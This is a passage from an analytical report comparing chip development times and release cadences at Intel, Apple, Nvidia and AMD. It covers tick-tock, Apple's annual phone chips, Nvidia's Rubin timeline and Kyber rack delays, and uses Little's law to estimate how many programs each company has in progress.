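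A design is node-locked when the company can't easily make it with any other process. Engineers draw a chip's layout to the rules of a particular node, which set how small the transistors can be and how close together the wires can run. The node also affects the microarchitecture, because smaller transistors leave room for more circuitry in each core and their speed determines how much work the core can do per clock cycle. On an older node, the same core takes up more space and uses more power, so engineers have to lay it out again and may have to redesign parts of it.

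Suppose Intel plans three chips for a new node: a tick in January of year 1, a tock in January of year 2 and an optimization in January of year 3. If the tock has a design fault that takes a year to fix, the tick can still come out on time, and Intel can sell an improved version of it while it fixes the tock. If the node itself is three years late, Intel can't make any of the three chips before year 4, even if it finishes the tock's design early or hires more designers. If Intel also insists on proving the node with a tick first, the tock moves to year 5 and the optimization to year 6.

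Under tick-tock, Intel didn't have to solve the problems of a new process and a new design in the same chip. But the tock and everything after it depended on the new process, so if that process didn't work at all, they were all delayed. Intel used one core design across laptops, desktops and servers, so the same delay affected most of its processor business.

The number of unfinished programs can also grow. If a company starts a new architecture every 27 months and can't release any for three years, it adds one or two to those already in progress. It has to keep engineers on the delayed designs, or bring them back later to update features that competitors have overtaken. It can instead start fewer programs, but that leaves a gap in its releases several years later.

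Park recorded a small case of the same problem. One team taped out its chip two months early but couldn't test it for those two months because the group responsible for the package (the casing that connects a chip to its circuit board) wasn't ready.

### Rocket Lake

Intel designed a new core, Sunny Cove, for 10 nm and used it in Ice Lake. Under the usual order, it would have followed Cannonlake by about a year, so Intel probably first planned to release it in late 2017. It reached low-power laptops in 2019. Desktop chips needed higher clock speeds, which the mature 14 nm process could still deliver, so Intel backported the core for Rocket Lake, meaning it adapted the design to the older 14 nm node.

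Intel later said it settled the plan for the backport in the first quarter of 2019. Rocket Lake went on sale at the end of March 2021, so the work took about two years, even though the core already existed. Intel used that core, Sunny Cove, because the newer Willow Cove, meant for its next laptop chips, was still in development when the project began. Laptops with Willow Cove had been on sale for months by the time Rocket Lake reached customers.

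James (2021) calls the chip a stopgap and reports Intel's figures of a 19% gain over the previous generation and a top speed of 5.3 GHz. The larger transistors made each core bigger, and the chip had at most eight cores, two fewer than Comet Lake. Chips and Cheese found that it used a lot of power to reach its high speeds and did not match AMD's Zen 3 processors. Intel replaced it in November 2021 with Alder Lake, which had another new core and used an improved version of the 10 nm process.

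Intel could have started a backport much earlier, but this was hard to justify because the new node would have seemed likely to be ready first. In July 2015, Intel expected Cannonlake in about two years, roughly as long as a backport would take, and in early 2018 it expected volume production within the year. A backport started in 2015 could have brought the new core to desktops two or three years sooner, provided the core was far enough along and Intel could spare engineers from its other programs.

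### Intel's schedule since 2021

Intel promised in 2018 to make its designs less dependent on particular nodes. It needed that flexibility in 2024 for Arrow Lake, a family of processors that it had planned to make partly on a node called 20A. In September Intel dropped 20A from its product plans and relied mainly on outside manufacturers instead, but Arrow Lake still reached desktop buyers in October. The switch was much easier than backporting Sunny Cove because Intel had already designed versions of Arrow Lake for TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for much of the industry.

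Intel also announced a return to tick-tock in March 2021, as reported in AnandTech's *Intel to Revive ‘Tick-Tock’ Model, Unquestioned CPU Leadership Performance in 2024/2025* (2021). According to TechPowerUp, it then used the term in an investor presentation for the first time in over six years. Releases since then have followed the original pattern only loosely. Intel has often had separate laptop and desktop designs, manufactured by different companies, so a single alternating sequence no longer describes everything it sells.

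Intel's main laptop line is still close to a yearly schedule. Core Ultra Series 2 went on sale in September 2024. Series 3, code-named Panther Lake, followed 16 months later, in January 2026, and was Intel's first family on the 18A node. Roach (2026) reports in *Intel teases next-gen Nova Lake CPUs as Intel Core Ultra Series 4* that Intel confirmed on December 1, 2026 that the next generation, Nova Lake, would be Series 4 and was "arriving soon". Roach expects Intel to present it in January.

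More precise dates for Nova Lake come only from leaks. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Core Ultra 400 'Nova Lake' launch schedule leaks out* reports that mass production will begin in the last quarter of 2026 and the first processors will arrive in the first quarter of 2027. Khullar (2026), in *Intel Nova Lake leak points to Core Ultra Series 400 branding*, reports a staggered release, with a 52-core desktop flagship that might not appear until late 2027. Servers will get the new design after desktops, if TechSpot's *Intel says Nova Lake, its next major CPU architecture* is right that an Intel vice president was referring to Nova Lake.

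If the first desktop chips arrive in the first quarter of 2027, they will come 27 to 29 months after Arrow Lake, about the same as the old gap between tocks. The flagship may not arrive until about three years after Arrow Lake.

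## Apple's annual processors

Apple designs processors only for its own products, and it has put a new one in its phones about once a year since the A4 in 2010. *Apple A20 Pro Tech Specs* (Sokolovsky, 2026) gives the newest one's release date as September 18, 2026. That is 16 generations in the little over 16 years since the A4, or an average of one every 12.2 months. Since 2012, each has come out in September except the A14, which came out in October 2020. Intel's yearly releases were never as regular, even when its tick-tock schedule was working well.

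Most of what outsiders know about how long these programs take comes from interviews with Johny Srouji, who joined Apple in 2008 to lead development of the A4 (Apple, 2026) and has run its chip work since. His figure seems to rise from three years in 2017 to "three or four" in 2020 and four in 2023, though he didn't quite say four.

### What Srouji's figures measure

The 2017 figure is for the A11, the processor in the iPhone 8 and iPhone X. Srouji told the news site Mashable that Apple starts planning a chip by looking three years ahead. MacStories' *Apple's Bionic Advantage* quotes the Mashable reporter, who took this to mean that the A11 was in development when Apple was shipping the iPhone 6 with its A8 chip. The iPhone 6 went on sale in September 2014, three years before the iPhone 8.

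In om.co's *Steve Jobs's last gambit* (2020), Srouji says Apple designs its chips "like three or four years ahead of time", when he and Craig Federighi, the head of software, define what they want to deliver. In the transcript of his November 2023 interview with CNBC's Katie Tarasov, *CNBC Interview*, he says the hardware, software and chip teams can define a chip "three, four years ahead of time together". AppleInsider summarised this as development starting four years before release, which leaves out the three-year figure.

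All these statements describe the time between deciding what a chip should do and selling it. That is close to the full development time because it starts with the architecture stage and, unlike OpenAI's nine months for Jalapeño, includes manufacturing. But "define" could refer to work by a few planners, with most of the engineers joining a year later. Srouji was also promoting new products in these interviews, and long lead times make a company look far-sighted.

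The apparent rise is probably due to looser wording. The 2020 and 2023 statements give the same range, and the 2017 figure falls inside it. Federighi also said in 2020 that the hardware and software teams try to look three years ahead.

There probably was a real increase before 2017. Apple shipped the A4 about two years after Srouji arrived, with a team that grew from 40 or 50 engineers to a couple of hundred. Srouji told CNBC that Apple first licensed the parts it couldn't design better, then replaced them one at a time with its own designs. The A11 was the first chip with Apple's own graphics processor.

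Digital Trends reports a former Apple engineer's claim that the M1, Apple's first processor for Mac computers, was fast because of plans made for its cores a decade earlier. Apple released a new generation of cores nearly every year in between, so this doesn't mean the M1 took ten years to develop.

### The A11's neural engine

The A11 was also Apple's first chip with a neural engine, a group of circuits specialised for the arithmetic in neural networks. It could perform up to 600 billion operations a second. Apple used it for Face ID, which unlocks the phone by recognising the owner's face, and Animoji, cartoon characters that copy the user's expressions. Srouji called it "a bet we made three years ahead", so Apple must have made the decision in about September 2014.

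Apple had little evidence of demand at that point. Few apps ran neural networks on the phone itself, so there were no sales or usage figures to go by. Neural networks had been winning image-recognition contests since 2012, though, so the Mashable reporter (not Srouji) overstates the case in writing that "we weren't even talking about AI" on phones back then. NDTV's *The iPhone X Looks Great*, from 2017, describes Huawei as also betting on AI in phones. If Huawei's chips took about three years to develop, the company committed to AI long before it could see Apple's chips.

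Apple could also create some of the demand for a new chip feature itself. With the neural engine, it only had to guess whether its own face recognition would be ready in time and worth having, while a company that sells chips to phone makers would have had to guess whether phone makers would want the feature.

Apple also risked fairly little on the neural engine. Ordinary processors and graphics processors can run neural networks too, and Srouji argued for special circuits on the grounds that they use much less energy. If the neural engine had failed, Apple could perhaps still have shipped Face ID, with slower unlocking or a shorter battery life. If no one had found further uses for it, Apple would have wasted some engineering time and a small area on each chip. Instead, its uses multiplied. The M1 has a 16-core version, and by 2023 Srouji was citing the neural engine as a reason Apple's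 devices were ready for generative AI, which Apple is very unlikely to have planned for in 2014.

The date of the bet doesn't show when Apple's feature freeze happens. Srouji told Mashable that the plan could still change if another team asked for something new. Phil Schiller, then head of marketing, said Apple had sometimes asked the chip team to deliver on a different schedule from the one it had planned for years, and the team had done it. Neither said how late such requests could come.

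### Overlapping programs

Apple releases a new phone chip every 12 months and takes 36 to 48 months to develop each one, so by Little's law it has three or four in development at a time. When the A8 went on sale in September 2014, the A9 was a year from release, the A10 was two years away, and work on the A11 was just starting.

Srouji told CNBC that thousands of engineers in the United States, Europe, Israel and elsewhere work on Apple's chips. Apple has stated the lead time but not how many phone chips it develops at once. The overlap is therefore an inference, though a safe one because the lead times are so long.

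How Apple divides the work is much less certain. It might have a separate team for each chip, as Nvidia did in the 1990s, or two groups taking turns, as Intel's design centres did. Srouji said Apple concentrates separately on technologies such as the main processor, graphics and camera processing. This suggests permanent teams of specialists who supply every generation, plus a smaller group that combines their work into each chip, but Apple hasn't confirmed any of these arrangements.

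### A launch date that barely moves

Apple launches its main phones every fall, in time for Christmas shopping. Its engineers design the processor for the heat and battery limits of those phones, and the software team plans new features around it. If the chip were three months late, Apple couldn't buy a replacement elsewhere and would have to delay the phone past the holidays or use the previous year's processor.

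Apple works hard to avoid delays. When the Covid pandemic began, engineers were testing the M1 and could no longer inspect the chips together in the laboratory. Delay "wasn't an option", according to a Wall Street Journal interview with Srouji quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Johny Srouji Gives Rare Media Interview*, so the team set up cameras and inspected the chips remotely. The M1 came out in November 2020. That year's iPhone was about a month late, so the date can move slightly in an emergency.

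A program that falls behind therefore has to catch up in some other way. Apple can move engineers from a later chip, which puts the later chip at risk, or it can leave something out of the delayed one.

### The graphics processor missing from the iPhone 14 Pro

In December 2022 Wayne Ma reported in The Information, a technology news site, that Apple had planned a generational leap in graphics for the iPhone 14 Pro but had to abandon it. The new graphics processor would have supported ray tracing, a way of drawing scenes by following the paths of light rays. Early prototypes drew more power than software simulations had predicted, enough to threaten battery life and make the phone too hot. Apple instead used a graphics design taken largely from the previous year's chip, the A15, and released the phone in September 2022 as usual.

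If those prototypes contained real A16 chips (the iPhone 14 Pro's processor), Apple found the problem after its first tape-out and then needed at least one more, plus another two or three months in the factory. That would have left little time to redesign the new graphics processor. The A15's graphics had already worked in millions of phones. TSMC made the A16 with a refined version of the A15's process, so the A15's graphics design probably needed only modest changes.

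The evidence for this account comes from a handful of unnamed people. MacTech (2022) quotes The Information's article as citing two of them on the danger of overheating and four on the reuse of the old design. Several other outlets ran the story, but they were summarising that article without separate confirmation. MacRumors' *iPhone 14 Pro Faced 'Unprecedented' Setback* (2022) repeats the claim that the setback was unprecedented in Apple's chip design, which outsiders can't check.

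The public evidence fits the report. AppleInsider's *Apple chipmaking stumbles led to less impressive iPhone 14 Pro* notes that benchmarks showed only a modest improvement over the year before. Ray tracing arrived in the next phone chip, the A17 Pro, in September 2023. But the evidence would look the same if Apple had always planned ray tracing for 2023. The report is unproven but probably right, since four people gave The Information the same account of the reused design.

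If that account is right, dropping ray tracing from the A16 delayed the feature by 12 months. If Apple had released a new chip only every second year, buyers would have waited until 2024 for it, and Apple would have been under more pressure to delay the phone and fix the design. Yearly releases make it easier to leave out an unfinished feature, but they also make such problems hard to spot from outside. The A16 came out on time, and Intel likewise kept up its yearly releases while its new designs were stuck.

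### One set of cores for phones and Macs

Apple releases many more chips than its annual phone processors. Srouji counted 11 M-series processors for Macs in the three years to November 2023: four in the M1 family, four in the M2 family and three in the M3 family. Apple therefore released one every 3.3 months on average. If each had been a complete development program of three to four years, Apple would have had 11 to 15 of them in progress at once, in addition to three or four phone chips.

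Apple designs a core once and uses it in several chips. The M1 and the A14 phone chip contain the same two kinds of processor core, one fast and one energy-efficient. The A14 has two fast cores and four efficient ones, while the M1 has four of each and twice as many graphics cores. Larger chips in the family have more copies of these cores, and the M1 Ultra is two M1 Max chips joined together. Srouji said Apple planned this from the start, designing an iPhone architecture that it could later scale up to the iPad and the Mac.

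Each extra chip still needs its own layout, verification, masks and testing. Apple doesn't publish how long this work takes. If it takes 18 months once the cores are ready, then at one chip every 3.3 months, Apple would have five or six of these smaller projects in progress at once, instead of 11 to 15 full programs.

Because M-series chips share cores with iPhone chips, most are closer to derivatives than to new architectures. Counting each one as a new design would suggest that Apple produces several a year, when it introduces new cores about once a year. Sharing cores doesn't shorten the work of developing them, and a serious fault in one could delay both phones and Macs. Improvements also reach both product lines, as when the M3 brought ray tracing to Macs within weeks of its arrival on the iPhone 15 Pro.

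### The 2026 processors

This year, Apple's 2 nm processors reached the Mac before the iPhone. *Here's what Apple's new A20 Pro chip means for you* (The News International, 2026) identifies the M6, which appeared in the Mac mini in August, as Apple's first 2 nm processor. The A20 Pro followed in September in the iPhone 18 Pro and was the first smartphone processor on TSMC's 2 nm process, according to *Apple's A20 Pro chip puts the iPhone 18 Pro well ahead* (Triggs, 2026).

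*Apple Unveils A20 Pro as First 2nm Smartphone Chip* (Charlton, 2026) describes a "brand new architecture" with two new fast cores, which Apple says are up to 20% faster, and four new power-saving cores. Apple therefore introduced a new process and new cores in the same phone chip, which Intel designed tick-tock to avoid. The M6 probably uses the same cores, since Apple executives told Hindustan Times (*‘A historical rewind’ is reshaping Apple’s silicon strategy*, 2026) that they can scale one architecture across all the company's products. Sokolovsky also lists the A20 Pro with either five or six cores, which suggests that Apple makes two versions of one design by switching off a core.

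If Srouji's three to four years still hold, Apple defined the A20 Pro between September 2022 and September 2023. ChatGPT came out early in that period, in November 2022. Triggs writes that Apple had a lot to say about the new chip's AI abilities, but Apple may have settled the main plan before it knew how popular chatbots would become.

Apple made Srouji chief hardware officer in April 2026, with responsibility for all its hardware, and John Ternus, who previously ran hardware engineering, became chief executive on September 1, according to Christoffel (2026) in *John Ternus just revealed his priorities in first introduction as Apple CEO*. Under Srouji, Sri Santhanam now oversees silicon and Tim Millet oversees platform architecture, according to Miller (2026) in *Apple splits hardware team into five key areas, per report*. Both have been at Apple for at least 18 years. The first phone chip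 they plan from the start in their new roles should reach customers in 2029 or 2030.

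## Nvidia's yearly AI accelerators

Nvidia earns more than 90% of its revenue from data centers, which use its chips to train and run AI models. The company still calls these chips graphics processing units (GPUs), though the industry also calls them accelerators. Nvidia used to launch a new generation about every two years: Ampere in 2020, Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024. In May 2024, Jensen Huang told investors that another chip would follow Blackwell and that "we are on a one-year rhythm", as Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA Accelerates GPU, CPU, & AI Platform Roadmap*.

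On June 2 at Computex, a trade show in Taipei, Huang said that Blackwell Ultra, an improved version of Blackwell, would come in 2025 and a new architecture, Rubin, in 2026, according to Techgoondu's *Nvidia steps on the pedal in AI race* (2024). Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia unveils Blackwell successor* quotes Huang's plan to build an entire data center at a time and sell it in parts, so a new generation brings new networking chips as well as new GPUs, and often a new CPU, the general-purpose processor that works alongside the GPUs.

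Huang explained the change in a September 2025 podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). He said AI companies were gaining users quickly, and each user needed more tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) because newer models reason at length before they answer. Transistors were no longer getting cheaper, and data centers couldn't easily get more power. The cost of serving users would therefore keep climbing unless each year's machines did much more work for the same money and electricity. One interviewer relayed a competitor's view that the yearly schedule also makes it almost impossible for others to keep up, much as Nvidia's three teams had made it hard for rivals to keep up in the 1990s.

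### The A100's four years

Nvidia announced the A100, the main Ampere accelerator, in May 2020. Jonah Alben, who co-led the company's GPU engineering, had spent the previous four years working on it, according to the company blog post *Get Inside Look at the Journey to NVIDIA Ampere GPUs* (Finkle, 2020). That puts the start around May 2016, a year before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. With a new generation every two years and four years of work on each, Nvidia had about two generations in development at any time.

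Alben may have counted from the start of planning, long before most of the engineers joined, and his four years end with the announcement instead of the first volume shipments. The figure is still close to the three to four years at Apple and the four to five at Intel. The A100 was also unusually hard to make. With 54 billion transistors, it was the largest processor on a 7 nm process, and Alben's team had to keep it within the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

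Nvidia doesn't seem to have given an equally plain figure for Blackwell or Rubin. Huang came closest in a March 2026 podcast interview with Fridman (*Transcript for Jensen Huang*). He said that researchers invent new AI model architectures about every six months, while new hardware architectures come about every three years, so Nvidia has to anticipate what AI will need two or three years ahead. Nvidia actually releases new architectures more often than every three years, so Huang was probably speaking loosely. The two or three years sounds more like the time from feature freeze to shipment, which would put the freeze between month 12 and month 24 of a four-year program.

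Huang put the Blackwell generation's research and development budget at roughly $10 billion, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA spent $10 billion on developing its next-generation Blackwell GPU*. Nvidia spent $8.7 billion on all its research and development in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024, two months before it announced Blackwell. Nvidia must therefore have spread Blackwell's development over at least two years, and probably more, since it was also funding other products.

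Nvidia also says little about how many generations it develops at once, but its roadmap reaches about three years ahead. In *Jensen Huang*, another podcast interview, Huang told Patel in April 2026 that Vera Rubin (the Rubin GPU combined with a new CPU called Vera) would come out that year, followed by Vera Rubin Ultra, Feynman and a product he hadn't named yet. If each took four years to develop, Little's law would give four generations in development at a time, but some of them are probably much smaller projects.

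### New architectures every two years

Nvidia's yearly releases alternate between new architectures and Ultra versions.

| Generation | Launch year | Kind | CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | 2020 | New architecture | None from Nvidia |
| Hopper | 2022 | New architecture | Grace |
| Blackwell | 2024 | New architecture | Grace |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | Derivative | Grace |
| Rubin | 2026 | New architecture | Vera |
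| Rubin Ultra | 2027 (planned) | Derivative | Vera |
| Feynman | 2028 (planned) | New architecture | Rosa |

Nvidia still releases new architectures two years apart, as it did before Huang announced the one-year rhythm, but it now releases an updated version of the existing architecture in the years between. Mujtaba lists Blackwell Ultra with the same manufacturing process, CPU and type of memory as Blackwell. Rubin Ultra also keeps Rubin's CPU and type of memory, but Mujtaba guesses that it will move to a newer process, which would make it a bigger change than Blackwell Ultra was.

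Yearly releases therefore do little to speed up an idea that needs a new architecture. Under the assumptions used earlier for a 48-month program, such an idea still takes 48 months on average to reach customers. Only an idea that fits into an Ultra version, such as adding more of the same memory, can reach them sooner.

The alternation also reduces the number of large programs. If a new architecture takes four years and an Ultra version takes up to two, Nvidia needs about two architectures and at most one Ultra version in development at a time. This adds less work to the old schedule than four full programs would. It's unclear whether the alternation will continue after 2028. The 2029 product would be Feynman Ultra if it did, but Huang said he hadn't introduced that product's name, which could mean that Nvidia plans something else.

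Counting individual chips gives a larger number. Huang said in the September 2025 interview that a company can't compete in this market unless it works on "six, seven, eight chips a year". If Nvidia finished six to eight a year and each took three years, it would have 18 to 24 chips in development at once. Many of them must be derivatives or relatively simple networking chips, so this count overstates the work.

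Nvidia's schedule only partly resembles Intel's tick-tock, because Nvidia seems to have introduced a new process and a new architecture together in Rubin, with the Ultra versions coming afterwards. Nvidia also relies on TSMC and its other customers, including Apple, to get each new process ready, so it doesn't need to test the process on a simple chip first.

### How much of the improvement comes from the chip

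Huang claims enormous gains from one generation to the next. He said in September 2025 that Blackwell was 30 times better than Hopper "in one year", although the two architectures came out two years apart. In April 2026 he told Patel that he had promised 35 times the energy efficiency and that an analyst later found 50 times. On its product page, Nvidia says Blackwell Ultra has up to 50 times better performance and 35 times lower cost, presumably also compared with Hopper. The figures apply to running AI models, and "up to" suggests that they come from favourable cases.

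Huang says smaller transistors contribute very little of this. He told Patel that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more and cheaper transistors, now brings an improvement of about 25% a year. That compounds to a factor of about 1.6 over two years.

Nvidia also put more silicon into each GPU. Advanced HPC's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture* reports that Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, nearly four times as many as the A100. Blackwell has two dies (separate pieces of silicon) where Hopper had one. Each is as large as the lithography machines allow, and a fast connection lets the two work as one GPU. Blackwell can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, while Hopper needed at least 8 bits. Halving the bits roughly doubles the arithmetic a given area of silicon can do, provided the AI model tolerates the lower precision.

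Multiplying these three factors gives a rough idea of the GPU's share:

1.6 (smaller transistors) × 2 (second die) × 2 (shorter numbers) ≈ 6

The GPU alone explains perhaps a sixfold gain on the kind of work where Nvidia claims Blackwell is 30 times better. If that claim is right, a factor of about five is left for the networking, the memory and the software. This estimate is crude because the three factors probably overlap, and a second die also uses more power, so it doesn't help much with energy efficiency.

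The network accounts for much of the rest because the largest AI models don't fit on one GPU. Earlier machines linked GPUs in groups of eight through a fast connection called NVLink. The main Blackwell system links 72, which fill a whole rack (a cabinet of computing equipment). Huang told Fridman that Nvidia enlarged the group for mixture-of-experts models, which split their work among many specialised parts. Together, the 72 GPUs can hold one such model and pass data quickly between its parts.

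Huang explained the need to improve everything at once with Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a computer gains when only part of its work gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original running time that an improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. In Huang's example, calculation takes half the time, so p is 0.5. A GPU that calculates ten times faster then makes the whole job only 1.8 times faster, and an infinitely fast one would only double the speed. For a job to run 30 times faster, no more than a thirtieth of the original running time can be left unimproved. A better GPU therefore needs better networking and memory.

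Nvidia still faces long development times, because the networking equipment also consists of chips that engineers have to design, tape out and test. The memory also has a long lead time. Rubin uses HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, which other companies develop and make. Huang told Fridman that about three years earlier, when only a few supercomputers used this kind of memory, he had persuaded several manufacturers to invest in it.

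Software can improve much faster than hardware. Nvidia's GPUs are programmable, so new methods of running AI models can reach machines that customers already own. In a March 2026 keynote, Huang said that a single software optimization benefits millions of installed GPUs (Nvidia, 2026). Part of the gain that Nvidia attributes to a new generation may therefore come from software its engineers wrote after finishing the hardware.

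### Rubin from announcement to first sales

Rubin's dates show how much of a program takes place before a "yearly" product reaches anyone.

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Huang names Rubin in public |
| August 2025 | Huang says Nvidia has taped out six Rubin chips |
| October 2025 | Planned start of trial production |
| March 2026 | Planned completion of the final design |
| Spring 2026 | Nvidia begins to ramp up production of components |
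| August 2026 | First racks ship to paying customers |
| Quarter to October 25, 2026 | Nvidia sells about $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems |

Huang announced the tape-outs on August 22, 2025, during a visit to TSMC, according to the Taipei Times (2025). A few days later, Nvidia said in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the chips were in the factory, and listed the GPU, the Vera CPU and four networking chips. The dates for trial production and the final design come from a Taiwanese newspaper report summarised in TrendForce's *Jensen Huang Visits Taiwan as Rubin Trial Production Nears* (2025). If those dates are right, Nvidia expected to keep correcting the design for about seven months after the first tape-outs, which fits the survey finding that first silicon is rarely good enough to sell.

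Production of Vera Rubin components ramped up in the spring of 2026, and the first paid shipments of complete racks followed in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. On August 26, Huang described Vera Rubin as "now in full production", according to Nvidia.

The first Rubin racks shipped 26 months after Huang named Rubin and at least a year after the tape-outs. Rubin must have taken longer than 26 months to develop, since Huang could already describe its main parts and give a release year when he named it. If it took four years, like the A100, Nvidia started work around August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. If it took three, Nvidia started around August 2023.

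The long lead time forced Nvidia to guess what AI would be doing in 2026. According to Huang, it built the Blackwell racks to run large language models and the Vera Rubin racks to run agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. When Fridman suggested that Nvidia must have finished the design before the best-known coding agents appeared, Huang replied that a digital worker would obviously have to open files, look things up and use tools, and that he had described such a system at Nvidia's conference two years earlier. Nvidia's 2024 conference talks can confirm that he expected agents, but not how much he changed Rubin's design because of it.

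Nvidia could still make late changes to what went into the racks. In September 2025, just after the Rubin tape-outs, Huang spoke of CPX, a newly announced chip for processing long inputs and generating video. Tom's Hardware reported from Nvidia's conference that by March 2026 the company had shelved CPX and planned to ship, within the year, chips from Groq, which specialised in chips that generate answers quickly.

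The Groq chips took so little time because they already existed. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang said that the two companies had started working together perhaps six months before their deal, which they announced around Christmas 2025. Under the deal, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its team. The planned shipments would come about a year and a half at most after the joint work began. Using a finished design shortened the wait for Nvidia's customers, but Groq had already spent years developing the chip, and Huang had been thinking for two or three years about how to divide the work between different kinds of chips.

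### From shipment to use

Nvidia sold about $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Within three months of the first racks, the new systems made up nearly a fifth of the quarter's $107.6 billion in data center revenue. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, had predicted in August that Vera Rubin would be the fastest product ramp in the company's history. Data center revenue had more than doubled in a year, which made a record in dollars easier to set.

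Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that the largest cloud companies also brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. "Production" here means that the machines were doing useful work in a data center, whereas Huang used "full production" in August to mean that factories were making them in quantity.

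The saving came from work already done on Grace Blackwell's racks and has little to do with how fast Nvidia can develop a chip. Grace Blackwell was difficult because it introduced the 72-GPU rack, which Huang called "backbreaking work" in the Stratechery interview. Data centers had to change their buildings for it. The new racks were also too dense for Nvidia to keep assembling its supercomputers from parts at the customer's site, so suppliers built and tested each rack before shipping it at a weight of two or three tons. Vera Rubin has the same number of GPUs in a rack, so suppliers and customers had already solved many of the problems. The faster start gained customers about a month, or roughly 2% of a four-year program.

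Even a fast ramp requires preparation long before the first shipment. Huang said in September 2025 that Nvidia had to start arranging manufacturing capacity a year in advance. The Vera Rubin rack has about 200 suppliers and more than a million components. By November 2026 Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion, Shilov reports, and Kress said that some supply agreements ran to the end of the decade. These long lead times help explain why Nvidia publishes its roadmap so early. A memory manufacturer that has to build a new production line needs to know what Nvidia will buy in two or three years.

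### Blackwell's mask and the Kyber rack

The yearly schedule has had delays. In August 2024, after press reports that Blackwell would be at least three months late, Nvidia told investors that it had changed a Blackwell mask to increase the yield. It expected to begin ramping up production in the quarter ending in January 2025. In October 2024, Huang said that a design flaw had caused the low yield and that it was entirely Nvidia's fault.

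Blackwell counts as a 2024 product mainly because Nvidia announced it in March of that year. The production ramps of Blackwell and Rubin began somewhat less than two years apart, partly because Blackwell was late. Despite the delay, Nvidia kept its dates of 2025 for Blackwell Ultra and 2026 for Rubin, which other engineers were already developing.

Rubin Ultra may be delayed because its new rack, Kyber, is reportedly behind schedule. Nvidia designed Kyber to hold 144 GPUs, twice as many as the current rack, Oberon, and Huang showed it on stage in March 2026. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber would arrive in 2028, more than 12 months late, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026). *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) attributes the delay to problems with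 the midplane, a large circuit board that connects the modules inside the rack. Nvidia had also dropped a stopgap rack because customers objected to it, according to the same report.

Nvidia denied that its Kyber rack was delayed and said its roadmap was unchanged, according to Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*. About a week later, the company again said the roadmap was intact, but Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, notes that Huang did not address the Kyber reports. Suppliers in Taiwan thought a late rack was unlikely to change the chip roadmap, according to Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*.

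These accounts are easier to reconcile if "roadmap" refers to chips. Rubin Ultra could come out in 2027 as planned and go into the existing rack while Nvidia fixes Kyber. A GPU can work in more than one kind of rack, so it need not wait for a new one the way Intel's 10 nm designs had to wait for their manufacturing process. But according to Huang, much of the improvement from Hopper to Blackwell came from connecting more GPUs. If the same is true of Rubin Ultra, a late rack would remove much of the promised gain even with the chip on time.

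Huang's resignation as president and chief executive, announced on November 12, 2026, hasn't changed the published dates. Kress, now also interim chief executive, said five days later that "our roadmap is on track", and the company still plans Vera Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. Kerravala thinks Nvidia has shown it can carry out its plans without its founder but hasn't shown who will decide what comes next. If chip programs take three to four years, Nvidia made most of the important decisions about both products while Huang was in charge.

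Nvidia's planned Kyber rack, which would connect 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs, should provide an earlier test. If Rubin Ultra ships next year only in the current rack, Nvidia will have kept to its yearly schedule, but each rack will connect only 72 of the new GPUs.

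## What the four companies' schedules have in common and where they differ

In all four cases, developing a chip took roughly three to four times as long as the gap between releases. Two of the cases are Nvidia, once in the 1990s and once now. In the 1990s, Nvidia planned 18 months for each chip and released chips more than twice as often as Intel, which needed about 54 months for a new architecture. AMD, Intel's main rival in PC processors, provides a useful check because its ratio is similar.

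| Company | Release interval | Interval between new architectures | Development time | Implied programs in progress | Evidence for the development time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 1998–2000 | About 6 months | 11 to 17 months | 18 months | 3 | A business book's account of the plan |
| Intel, 2006–2015 | 13.6 months | 27 months | 4 to 5 years | 2 new architectures, plus ticks | Interviews with engineers, supported by launch dates |
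| Apple, phone chips | 12 months | About 12 months | 3 to 4 years | 3 or 4 | Interviews with Srouji |
| Nvidia, since 2024 | 12 months | 24 months | About 4 years | 2 new architectures, plus up to 1 Ultra version | Company statement about the A100, inference for later chips |
| AMD, 2017–2024 | 18 months | 44 months | 5 years or more | 1 or 2 new architectures, plus derivatives | Interviews with AMD's chief architect and technology chief |

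The number of programs each company has in progress is mostly inferred from Little's law. Apple's figure has some direct support, because Srouji said in late 2017 that his team was already working on chips for 2020, according to BGR. Apple hadn't yet released its 2018 and 2019 chips, so it had at least three in development.

### AMD's leapfrogging teams

AMD has described its overlapping programs more openly than the other three companies. Mike Clark, the lead architect of the first Zen processor, said that work on it began in 2012 and took five years to reach production (Cutress, 2021, *AnandTech Interviews Mike Clark, AMD's Chief Architect of Zen*). The first Zen chips went on sale in March 2017. About a year later, Clark said that Zen 5 was already under way, according to TechRadar's *AMD is already working on advanced Zen 5 processors*. Zen 5 reached desktop buyers in August 2024, more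 than six years after Clark's statement, although the early work may have involved only a few architects.

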